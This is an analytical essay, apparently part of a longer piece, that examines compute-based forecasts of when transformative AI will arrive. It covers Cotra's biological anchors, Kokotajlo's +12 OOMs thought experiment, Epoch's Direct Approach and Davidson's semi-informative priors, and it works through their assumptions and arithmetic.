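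Cotra also meant each anchor to cover more than the training run she used to illustrate it. She assumed that many other paths, which nobody had yet thought of, would be about as difficult, so the failure of the one she described would not refute the hypothesis. But it is hard to say how anyone could check how much compute a path would need when nobody has thought of it.

Her central estimate is thus a bound that she moved earlier for shortcuts and later for obstacles, guessing that the two roughly cancel. She admitted that she was combining many considerations that an ideal analysis would handle separately. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against this estimate than against the bound. 2050 can be a latest date as long as shortcuts only make AGI arrive sooner, but showing that it is about the middle requires knowing how much sooner, which depends on methods nobody has.

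Karnofsky stayed closer to the bound, though he also used judgement. He gave his own probability of transformative AI by each of three years, and the range of probabilities outside which he would struggle to understand someone's view.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

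He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he reduced it to 50% because he thinks anyone predicting something so dramatic bears the burden of proof. Cotra's figures suggest that by 2060 a project could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had forty years to improve their algorithms and collect data, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe's release and his writing. By 2100 they would have had eighty years, longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote.

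The bound supports only the lower end of each range, because a wasteful method that works sets a minimum probability for a given year but no maximum. Karnofsky refused to go above 50% for 2036 because every case he had heard for so early a date required several uncertain things to go right. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that most of what he would say against shorter timelines comes down to a lack of strong arguments for them, together with the burden of proof. A reader who places that burden differently could accept his bound and still expect AGI within five years.

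### Whether the wasteful method would work

Yudkowsky briefly considers a bound in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where his character OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound, meaning a value that the true one probably does not exceed. Eliezer answers that this assumes the design can produce human intelligence at all, and he thinks it probably can't. If someone scaled up the exact GPT architecture to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained it with the gradient descent methods of the time, he would mostly expect its prediction error to level off not far beyond GPT-3's. He guessed that it would behave like GPT-4, which did not yet exist, "but not much better".

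If he was right about that, more money would buy a bigger model that performs at about the same level. No value of B would then be large enough for the method, so the inequality would give no bound.

Yudkowsky had called the assumption that the GPT architecture would work tentative and probably false. Karnofsky replied that he didn't literally expect the exact architecture to work either, but he called a slightly modified version of the assumption tentative and probably true. He thought that something not too far from GPT was a strong contender, and that a project able to run such an extremely brute-force approach, with decades more of new ideas and training environments to draw on, would probably succeed. He considered this enough for a soft upper bound on the compute required.

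The two men disagree about whether there is a method that would work and whose compute requirement somebody can already estimate. A forecaster can put a limit on the compute requirement without knowing an efficient method, but needs some reason to believe that at least one method would suffice. Karnofsky has shown that the method may be very inefficient, but he still needs one, so to that extent the second premise of the dilemma survives his reply.

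Cotra's figures describe a particular kind of network trained in a particular way, and Karnofsky's modification allows decades of innovation to change it. The more change he allows, the more likely the network is to work, but the less relevant her figures are to how much compute it would need. A bound that depends on future ideas is also partly a forecast of when people will have them, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody can plot. Karnofsky keeps this problem small by allowing only for something fairly close to GPT, but he has no measurement of how close is close enough.

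Even so, the bound can still be useful to someone who doubts the method. In the example above, somebody who gives the method a 30% chance of working instead of 60% still gets a probability of at least 24% by 2060. The bound is worthless for that year only to someone who is nearly certain that the method would fail, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it probably would. Later models tested his guess about GPT, and by 2026 Astral Codex Ten was crediting Cotra with being right about the importance of scaling.

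### The problem of data

A commenter on Karnofsky's reply, greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, argued that the wasteful method might also fail for lack of suitable training data. GPT-3 was a lucky case because text was plentiful and the next word always supplied the right answer. If ordinary text contains too little information to teach general intelligence, developers would have no obvious way to use more computing power.

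Kokotajlo thought a company could pay people to build the training environments and collect the data it needed. If it spent $10 billion on computing for one training run, it could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. He also noted that Cotra had assigned a 10% probability to no amount of compute being enough with the ideas of 2020. Anyone more worried about data could raise that to 25% in her spreadsheet.

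greghb replied that data looks easy to buy because people have mostly collected the easy kind. Nobody knew how to produce data from which a model could learn the hardest tasks, or even how to tell whether the existing data would do. Some of the text used for training includes physics textbooks with the answers at the back, so a model that learned physics would predict that text a little better. But nobody could say whether there was enough of it for a model to learn physics that way.

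Karnofsky mostly agreed with greghb. He called the objection one of the most compelling to Cotra's forecast, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still kept roughly the same dates, because several decades is a long time, the internet holds a vast amount of information about human life, and he expected developers to work on whatever was still holding them back once computing became plentiful. That is a sensible guess about incentives, but expecting developers to find a method is weaker than already having one.

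He also suggested that developers might be able to train AIs by making them compete in something like natural selection, since he thought most of what made the human environment demanding came from people competing with one another. He expected this to take a lot of computing.

### Evolution as the method of last resort

Evolution is a more credible method than any other because it has already produced human intelligence. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character from about 2006 estimates that this took evolution 10⁴³ operations. Eliezer dismisses the estimate as irrelevant, for the same reason he dismisses Moravec's. Karnofsky found this hard to understand. He did not object to rejecting 10⁴³ as a median, but he saw good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He also suspected that whoever made the original argument meant it as an upper bound.

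Shimi defended Yudkowsky by describing evolution and human research as two paths through the space of possible designs. If the paths differ enough, and perhaps don't even lead to the same part of the space, you can't infer the length of one from the length of the other, and anyone who claims a connection has to show it. Another commenter thought the burden of proof was on those who deny a connection. Researchers study brains and partly copy them, so their search is bound to follow evolution's to some degree, and if they copied the brain completely, they would reach the same place whatever route they took. Shimi answered that copying by insight was still a very different process from evolving.

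Karnofsky didn't think the two paths had to be alike. He wrote that a difference between two processes is not a knockdown argument against guessing that the second will require no more than the first. This seems right for an upper bound, which requires only that people do no worse than evolution. Insight, the difference Shimi emphasised, should make them do better. Shimi's point is a stronger objection to using evolution to estimate how much compute people will actually need.

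Shimi's better objection was that the number may be too large and too uncertain to matter. He thought Yudkowsky would agree that simulating all of evolution in enough detail would produce AGI, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. Cotra counted only the operations in nervous systems, so a literal rerun would also need compute to simulate the world the animals lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews several criticisms of her 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate and proposes an alternative based on thermodynamics.

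The cost matters because Karnofsky relies on evolution for his confidence about 2100. He writes that by then projects could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Cotra's assumptions support this only with a large allowance for better algorithms. Under those assumptions, a dollar buys at most about 10²³ FLOP in 2100. If the largest economy had grown to $200 trillion, roughly ten times American GDP in 2020, 1% of it would buy 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude short of 10⁴¹. Her hundred-thousandfold gain from algorithmic progress closes most of that gap, and Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI this century at about 50% on the evolution anchor. So even the bound that seems to require the least knowledge of how to build AGI depends on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet.

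Karnofsky has sometimes put the conclusion more strongly. He wrote in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen that many different ways of running the analysis all point to transformative AI this century. Matthew Barnett, who had collected the old forecasts for testing Platt's law, disputed parts of the email on Twitter, and Karnofsky stood by nearly all of it in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. But the odds are about even under the evolution anchor, so "point to" must mean something fairly weak.

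### What the bound offers someone who needs a date

Several commenters argued about whether a bound that nobody can reach matters for dating AGI. One defender of such bounds imagined that all governments banned training runs more than ten times the size of the biggest so far, and that somebody then proved a run a hundred times that size would be enough for AGI. Nobody would ever do the larger run, but the defender argued that people should still expect AGI sooner than they did before the proof, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may well be enough after further research.

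A sceptic answered that programmers routinely cut a program's compute by a factor of ten, but that a cut by a factor of ten billion usually comes from a fundamentally different algorithm, whose compute requirement is unrelated to the old one's. He asked what would change if evolution had taken 10⁶⁰ operations instead of 10⁴³.

Another commenter answered the sceptic with a numerical example. Suppose we know only that the requirement lies between today's compute and an upper limit twenty orders of magnitude higher. A reasonable first guess is to spread the probability evenly, giving each order of magnitude 5%. If the limit is forty orders higher instead, each gets 2.5%, so doubling the distance to the limit halves the chance that the next few orders will be enough. The sceptic thought this was a wild way to reason about algorithms, and its defender offered it only as a starting point for someone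 with no other evidence.

The exchange shows that a bound yields a date only with an assumption about how the requirement is distributed below it. The even spread is one such assumption, and no fact about evolution supports it. Someone who thinks methods that need little compute are much likelier than those that need a lot can accept the same limit and get a far earlier median. By 2026 Astral Codex Ten called a date around the 2050s no longer plausible and described a discussion that ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. AGI in 2029 and AGI in 2049 would both satisfy Karnofsky's bound for 2060, but someone choosing a career would want to know which to expect.

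The bound is most informative for people who start from very late dates. One reader of the debate thought Cotra's work was useful only for persuading people who expected AGI after 2100 to consider earlier dates. Such people tend to treat the brain's computation, or evolution's, as the least that AGI could need, and it helps them to see the same numbers as something closer to a maximum. Another reader thought the work was more useful than that, because anyone who began with no idea whether AGI was one year or 10,000 years away would learn a great deal from the figures for the brain and evolution. The remaining unknown was how efficiently machines use computation compared with brains, which people could estimate from how much compute AI systems had used to match human performance on various tasks.

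Raymond D, another commenter, asked what the forecast was for. Karnofsky had written that anyone with separate reasons to expect AGI soon should not change their mind because of it, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to think there was too little evidence to give numbers at all. Karnofsky answered that Cotra's work was meant to make arguments about dates more concrete. He thought it might have shortened other people's timelines, but it had lengthened his own, because he learned from it that some brain-based arguments for early dates were weaker than he had supposed.

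One commenter pointed out that the burden of proof changes when the question is what to do. Wrongly expecting AGI late may leave someone unprepared, while wrongly expecting it early usually just means preparing too soon. Karnofsky agreed. He said that despite his forty-year median, he often acted as though AGI were ten to fifteen years away, partly because he thought his work would matter most in that case.

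## Estimating the requirement without brain comparisons

A forecaster can reject every comparison with brains and evolution and still use most of Cotra's calculation. Her projections of hardware, spending and algorithms work with any compute requirement, so the forecaster only needs another estimate of that requirement. Kokotajlo enters his own probabilities for how many orders of magnitude more compute a transformative model would need than the largest training runs of 2020 used. Cotra's anchors influence these probabilities, but so does his view of what people could build with a given amount of compute.

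### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) fixes an amount of compute and asks what people could do with it, whereas forecasters usually imagine an AI system and ask how much compute it would take. He supposes that in 2016 every computer becomes a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens, but projects like AlphaStar and GPT-3 use about 10³⁵ FLOP instead of about 10²³. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI would then appear by the end of 2020.

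This amounts to asking how likely it is that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Cotra's answer would be about 50%, since 10³⁵ is roughly the median of her combined distribution, which Kokotajlo estimated by measuring her graph with a ruler. Kokotajlo's own answer is 90%, and he says it would be 99% if he made no allowance for unknown unknowns or other people's opinions.

He supports this with five projects that the extra compute would allow. One of them, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar scaled up ten million times, from about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses to the size of a human brain. It would play all 30,000 games in the Steam library, each for as long as AlphaStar played StarCraft, and might learn skills that carry over between games. This would take 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute budget, and the rest could be used for predicting text and video and chatting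 with the public.

Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters and arranges many calls to it into a kind of bureaucracy. Some calls break a task into parts, others do the parts, and others combine the results. The developers would run 50,000 different bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, keep the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. At 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per call, the total is 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP. A commenter pointed out that running a model takes about two operations per parameter, not the six assumed here, but also that a useful call would normally involve many tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than one. This amount of compute would therefore probably allow much less of this evolution than Kokotajlo says.

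Crystal Nights reruns natural evolution in a simulated world. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution. They could start with large-brained land animals, reduce the amount of food big brains need, and add monoliths that dispense food to creatures that solve puzzles. In Skunkworks, engineers use much more detailed simulations and let an evolutionary search improve their designs. An evolutionary search had already designed an antenna for a NASA spacecraft, and a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's. Kokotajlo isn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal.

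The last project, Neuromorph, simulates a brain from an imperfect scan and fills in the missing details at random, within biologically plausible limits. A simulated year takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the budget allows 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. Rohin Shah asked why nobody had done this for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A smaller search of the same kind would cost about $3. He expected the human version to produce gibberish, because there would be far too many unspecified details to search through. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people, but admitted that he hadn't looked into the worm research. He thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, though still more likely than not.

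Much of the argument's persuasiveness comes from the number of routes. If five projects each had a 50% chance of success and failed independently, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But these projects wouldn't fail independently, because OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both need large neural networks to keep improving as they grow. Kokotajlo later estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that this improvement levels off within the next six orders of magnitude, and thought both projects would then probably fail.

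Kokotajlo also conceded that he had described how to train the systems without really arguing that they would be transformative. One commenter could not see how OmegaStar would automate a large part of the economy or speed up AI research. Kokotajlo thought it could do both, and that a long enough training run would reward planning and awareness of its own situation. Another reader pointed out that a StarCraft game takes thousands of steps and a war takes billions, and that allowing for this would bring the requirement back to something like Cotra's figures. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could gain power by talking to people, as politicians do, without planning a war step by step or controlling robots, so the two were estimating the compute needed for different abilities.

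### What 10³⁵ FLOP implies about smaller amounts

Nobody expects to have 10³⁵ FLOP soon, so the thought experiment shortens timelines only if it also makes smaller amounts more likely to be enough. Kokotajlo raises the probability at 10³⁵ from Cotra's 50% to a cautious 80%, and multiplies every probability below it by the same factor of 1.6. A 30% chance by a given date becomes 48%, and the median moves from just after 2050 to a little after 2040.

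In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Shimi, Collman and Perret doubted that Kokotajlo's argument scales down to smaller amounts of compute. Shimi asked why showing that a trillion dollars is enough to make something should make anyone more confident that a million is enough. If less compute would work, Shimi argued, Kokotajlo should have described how to do it with that amount.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose someone who knows very little about bridges guesses that a new one will take between 100 and a billion tons of steel. They then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They would rule out the high figures and spread the probability they had given those over all the lower ones, including 100 and 1,000 tons, rather than concentrate it just below 450,000.

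Another participant in the discussion used two coins to show why this can go wrong. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You then learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out 3. Scaling up the remaining chances would give 67% for a score of 1, but the right answer is still 50%, because the two coins are independent. Similarly, reaching AGI with only four more orders of magnitude of compute might depend on some surprising shortcut, and a list of ways to use twelve is no evidence of whether that shortcut exists.

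Kokotajlo accepted the example and argued instead from the shape of the distribution. He thinks someone who gives an 80% chance to twelve extra orders of magnitude being enough should give at least 50% to nine and perhaps 25% to six. He drew the curve of an imaginary reader who agrees with him about twelve but really doesn't want to believe in short timelines, and even that curve had 20% within six. To go lower, the reader would have to be strangely sure that the requirement lies just under twelve. Shimi thought a sharp drop beyond twelve was reasonable, because if a trillionfold increase isn't enough, the obstacle is probably something that one more order of magnitude wouldn't fix.

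Shimi's reason explains why probability would drop above the limit, but not why it would pile up immediately below it, so Kokotajlo is more convincing on this point. Twelve orders of magnitude is an arbitrary number, and most of his projects would look nearly as promising with eleven. But he grants that his own calculations for one of them, Crystal Nights, suggest it would fail with only six. The thought experiment gives the least support to the probability for the next few orders of magnitude, which matters most for near dates.

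### Probabilities for an unknown quantity

Shimi's broader objection was that a forecaster who drops the biological anchors still has to find out how much compute AGI needs. He thought Yudkowsky might change his mind if somebody produced evidence about the amount, but he saw none in his discussion with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo thinks a forecaster needs a distribution anyway, because anyone deciding whether to go to graduate school, or which research project to start, has to act on some view of when AGI will come. He considers Cotra's framework the best way to form that view because forecasters can add other concerns, such as a shortage of data or a coming paradigm shift, to the model. A forecaster who is unsure about the requirement can still do the calculation by spreading the probability more widely.

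Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says that a forecaster who cannot find a model with narrow predictions should put some numerical distribution on the uncertainty. He adds that this distribution describes the forecaster's own ignorance, and that someone who knows more may have a narrower one without being overconfident. Both sides therefore accept using probabilities, but they disagree about whether passing them through a calculation gives a better date than a direct guess.

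The calculation does at least show which disagreements matter. Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra used, gave a 65% chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute would be enough and a 25% chance that six would. Kokotajlo's own figure for twelve was 80% to 90%, but he didn't think 65% was crazy. He guessed that Carlsmith's numbers put the median at about ten orders, or 3 × 10³³ FLOP. When he entered that figure in a different online model of AI progress, he got a 50% chance of the singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, by 2033. Cotra's median requirement was only about thirty times larger, but her median date was 17 years later. Most of that gap must come from differences in the two models' assumptions other than the requirement.

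Shimi's point about evidence still holds, because a framework that accepts any distribution provides no way to distinguish a well-founded one from a hunch. Kokotajlo's five projects provide some evidence, but that evidence is his judgement of systems that nobody has built.

### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute requirement from measurements of language models. They object that Cotra's model has many adjustable parts and makes no predictions about the years before human-level AI, so nobody can test it on the past. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) presents their alternative, the Direct Approach. An autoregressive model produces a sequence by repeatedly predicting the next item, as a language model does with text.

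Researchers score such a model by its loss, the average surprise it registers at each token that actually comes next. Lower is better. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Barnett and Besiroglu use one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that Hoffmann's team fitted to real training runs, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the avoidable loss, L − E, falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Cutting that loss tenfold therefore takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

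A loss by itself tells nobody what a model can do. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret L − E as a measure of how easily a judge could tell the model's text from human text. Suppose the judge reads one token at a time, and knows exactly how likely each token is to come from the model and from a person. If E is the true unpredictability of human writing, every human-written token gives this ideal judge L − E units of evidence on average that a person wrote it. The judge needs about 1.76 units to reach 90% confidence. Real judges miss most of the clues, so they need S times as many tokens, where S is called the slowdown. The length of text a judge must read is then about

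k = 1.76 × S / (L − E)

The paper calls k the model's "k-performance". In its example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

The formula yields a compute requirement by comparison with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's team trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla's L − E was about 0.24. With a slowdown of 53, the middle of Epoch's estimates, a judge would recognize its text as machine-written after about 400 tokens, or 300 words. The middle estimate of the length necessary for a transformative model is about 21,000 tokens, more than fifty times longer, so L − E has to fall more than fiftyfold. Each tenfold reduction takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, so the model would need about eleven orders of magnitude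 more than Chinchilla used, or roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.

That nearly equals Cotra's median, but the agreement means little because the range around it is very wide. Both the slowdown and the required length come from polls of Epoch's staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. A tenfold change in either moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. If the two errors are independent, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution covers about 14 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the distance between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, varies these inputs to show how much the estimate depends on them.

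The advantage over Cotra's anchors is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and with well-calibrated confidence whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with the compute it actually took to master those games. Barnett and Besiroglu say nobody had yet tested the method this way.

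### From a limit to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu offer their figure as a soft upper bound. They argue that a model must be about as competent as a person to pass for one, but could be that competent without passing, just as a program can be superb at Go while playing in a way no human would. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett says he is not predicting that developers will train transformative models to copy people exactly. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), thought they should have said more clearly that their forecast was of an upper bound and was conditional on the scaling laws continuing.

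Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns the bound into a date. Epoch first reduced the probability of requirements near 10²⁵ FLOP, because training runs of about that size had not produced transformative AI. It then multiplied every requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³⁵ became about 10³². Epoch did this because it thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep learning with autoregressive models remains the dominant approach. The fraction 5/7 is a judgement, much like the one Cotra made when she used her own bound as a central estimate.

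Adding projections for spending, hardware and algorithms gives the model a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI. The probability of arrival is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The modellers revised the model several times after publication. In October 2023 they raised their estimates of growth in investment and algorithmic progress, and in January 2024 they stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century.

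They also warn that the outputs are not their "all-things-considered views" and only illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict. That caution matters because Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043, while the interactive model passes 47% more than a decade earlier.

### Whether imitating text amounts to AGI

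If the scaling law holds, the Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model needs to produce text that a given judge cannot tell from human text up to a given length. Applying this to transformative AI requires assuming that such a model is as competent as the people it imitates, and choosing what it should imitate. Epoch chose scientific papers because automating science would probably be transformative. The average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and the middle of the staff's estimates of the required length is nearly four times that.

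The safety of this step depends on what the judge is allowed to do. A judge who only reads the text can't tell a real experimental result from a well-invented one, so a model could pass without being able to do the science. The paper's definition allows for a stronger judge with tools and unlimited time, who could presumably repeat the experiments. Passing that test would show real competence, but such a judge would also miss far fewer clues, which would reduce the slowdown. If it fell from 53 to about 5, the requirement would rise by another 6.5 orders of magnitude. The method's moderate figure therefore assumes a fairly weak judge, and passing that judge's test wouldn't guarantee competence.

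A commenter on Barnett's post raised a problem with E. In the formula, E stands for the true unpredictability of human text, but Hoffmann's team measured the lowest loss that one kind of network could reach with one kind of training. If that loss is even slightly above the true value, a judge given enough text could always tell the model's writing from a person's, however much compute went into training. The method relies on the avoidable loss, which would be about 0.0045 at 10³⁵ FLOP. Hoffmann's team put E at about 1.69, so an error of 0.3% in E would be as large as the avoidable loss itself. Barnett largely agreed but did not think the problem was fatal. He wanted to improve on Cotra's model and thought he had probably done so.

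The law also assumes there will be enough data. It requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ tokens for a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly three million times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Hoffmann's team fitted the law to ordinary internet text, and nobody had checked it at anything like this scale. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* itself calls the approach a "very speculative framework".

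Even so, the Direct Approach answers Shimi's demand for evidence better than Kokotajlo's projects do. It uses a measured relation between compute and performance, and explains how further experiments could prove it wrong. But the second premise of the dilemma, that a forecaster can learn the requirement only from a method, still applies. The method here is to keep enlarging the same kind of model, and Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. A smooth curve over the observed range counts against his guess that the loss would level off just beyond GPT-3, but Epoch has to extend that curve by eleven more orders of magnitude.

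Researchers still need a separate argument for how much ability a given amount of compute would produce. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that an AI company might gain about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after it fully automates its own research. The post then has to address how much more capable that increase would make the company's AI.

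### How far an error in the requirement moves the date

A forecaster who accepts 10³⁵ FLOP can work out the date on a pocket calculator. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, which leaves twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year,

years from 2020 = log₁₀(requirement / 10²³) / log₁₀(g)

Twelve orders of magnitude take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. The table also covers the cases where the true requirement is a thousand times smaller or larger.

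| Requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 16.2 years (2036) | 8.7 years (2029) |
| 10³⁵ | 21.6 years (2042) | 11.7 years (2032) |
| 10³⁸ | 27.0 years (2047) | 14.6 years (2035) |

A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years at the faster one, while the choice between the two rates moves it by ten years. On these numbers, a forecaster who knew the requirement to within a factor of a thousand would do better to study the growth rate than to refine the estimate of the requirement.

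However, nobody knows the requirement that precisely. The middle 70% of Epoch's original distribution spans 14 orders of magnitude, which is about 25 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, or 14 years at 10.7-fold. Faster growth reduces the uncertainty about the date that comes from not knowing the requirement, but doesn't eliminate it.

The assumed growth rate can matter at least as much. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran an earlier version of Epoch's model with figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) made predictions about the coming decades. The median date was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected slower progress in algorithms, and they expected spending on training to grow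 by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch then assumed 34% to 91%. These differences moved the date by 29 years without any change in how the model estimates the requirement.

The table assumes steady growth. Spending on a training run can't outgrow the economy forever, so fast growth must eventually slow, and an error in the requirement then shifts the date more. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year until it reached 10³² FLOP and 3.6-fold after that, the next three orders would take 5.4 years instead of 2.9. Abram Demski, commenting on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, pointed to the much slower long-run trend in training compute, about one order of magnitude every six years. At that rate, twelve orders take 75 years, and a thousandfold error shifts the date by nearly 19. Kokotajlo replied that spending would rise as AGI came closer. He was confident that if six extra orders were enough with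 the ideas of 2020, transformative AI would arrive by 2030.

The table also treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute for the methods of 2020, so all progress counts as movement towards 10³⁵ on a single scale. Yudkowsky rejects this because he expects the builders of AGI to use a different approach, one that "eats computing power in a different way". Whether such a change can count as extra compute at all is itself disputed. Moravec's allowance for a thousandfold error, for instance, did not help once the field moved to methods that use most of their compute in training.

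## Forecasts that use no compute requirement

The dilemma's first premise is about forecasters who date AGI from the growth of compute, but many forecasters use other methods. Some count the years people have already spent trying to build it, some survey researchers, and some extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Their dates may still depend on something nobody knows, such as how hard AGI is to build, or how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can do everything else.

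### Updating on years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has received one message a year. Each message reports the resources that went into the field and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability of AGI this person should have in 2021. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the cost of hiring one.

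Davidson starts from a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of N days, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it rises tomorrow. This in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. AI research went 64 years without producing AGI, from 1956 to 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and 20% over the next 16 years. But it would also have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which Davidson thinks is far too optimistic for an ambitious project.

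He therefore generalises the rule so that it can start lower:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year of trying, and n is the number of failed years so far. The number v controls how quickly failures lower the chance, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. His central estimate of the first-year chance is 1 in 300.

After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. It would be 1/365 for 2022 if 2021 also failed, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The probability that all 16 years fail is

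363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%, as Davidson also finds. The long record of failure makes little difference, since it only lowers the annual chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The starting figure matters much more. A first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5% by 2036, and 1 in 100 gives 8.9%.

Davidson takes the starting figure from the histories of other technologies. In one comparison, he lists 11 major advances that scientific fields set out to make, with a median completion time of 75 years. His formula converts that median to a first-year chance of 1 in 76 and about a 10% probability of AGI by 2036. He chooses a lower figure, partly because AGI probably requires success at many separate things. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably choose a figure that differs from his by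 a factor of three or more.

Two of his variants count increases in research or compute instead of years. In the first, each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The field has grown faster than research in general, so this raises the central estimate to 8%. The second variant replaces researchers' work with the compute used in the largest training run. Compute was growing even faster, so the estimate rises to 15%.

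The second variant brings the compute requirement back. Giving every 1% increase in compute the same chance of producing AGI spreads the requirement over many orders of magnitude, and Davidson still has to decide how widely. One way he does this is to assume that a doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of compute. He also borrows from Cotra, assuming a 50% chance that AGI takes no more compute than a human lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) or, alternatively, no more than evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP). He admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of his report. His overall estimate gives 30% weight each to the years, the researchers and the compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

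The version that counts only years avoids the dilemma because it contains no amount of compute and no method, but it hardly dates AGI. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median date is 2255 for a forecast made in 1956 and 2383 after 64 years without AGI. Davidson lists among the framework's weaknesses that it excludes any evidence about how close AI is to AGI. Five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would have lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, even though language models went in that time from GPT-3 to systems that do much of their developers' programming.

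Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the model also treats AI research as a series of coin tosses with the same unknown chance of heads. A commenter on a copy of the article objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson responds to this sort of worry in an appendix, where he says he doesn't think the tosses are literally real and argues that his inputs affect the result much more than the choice of model does. He tested models in which AGI takes several steps, and within a few decades their annual probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

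### Asking researchers

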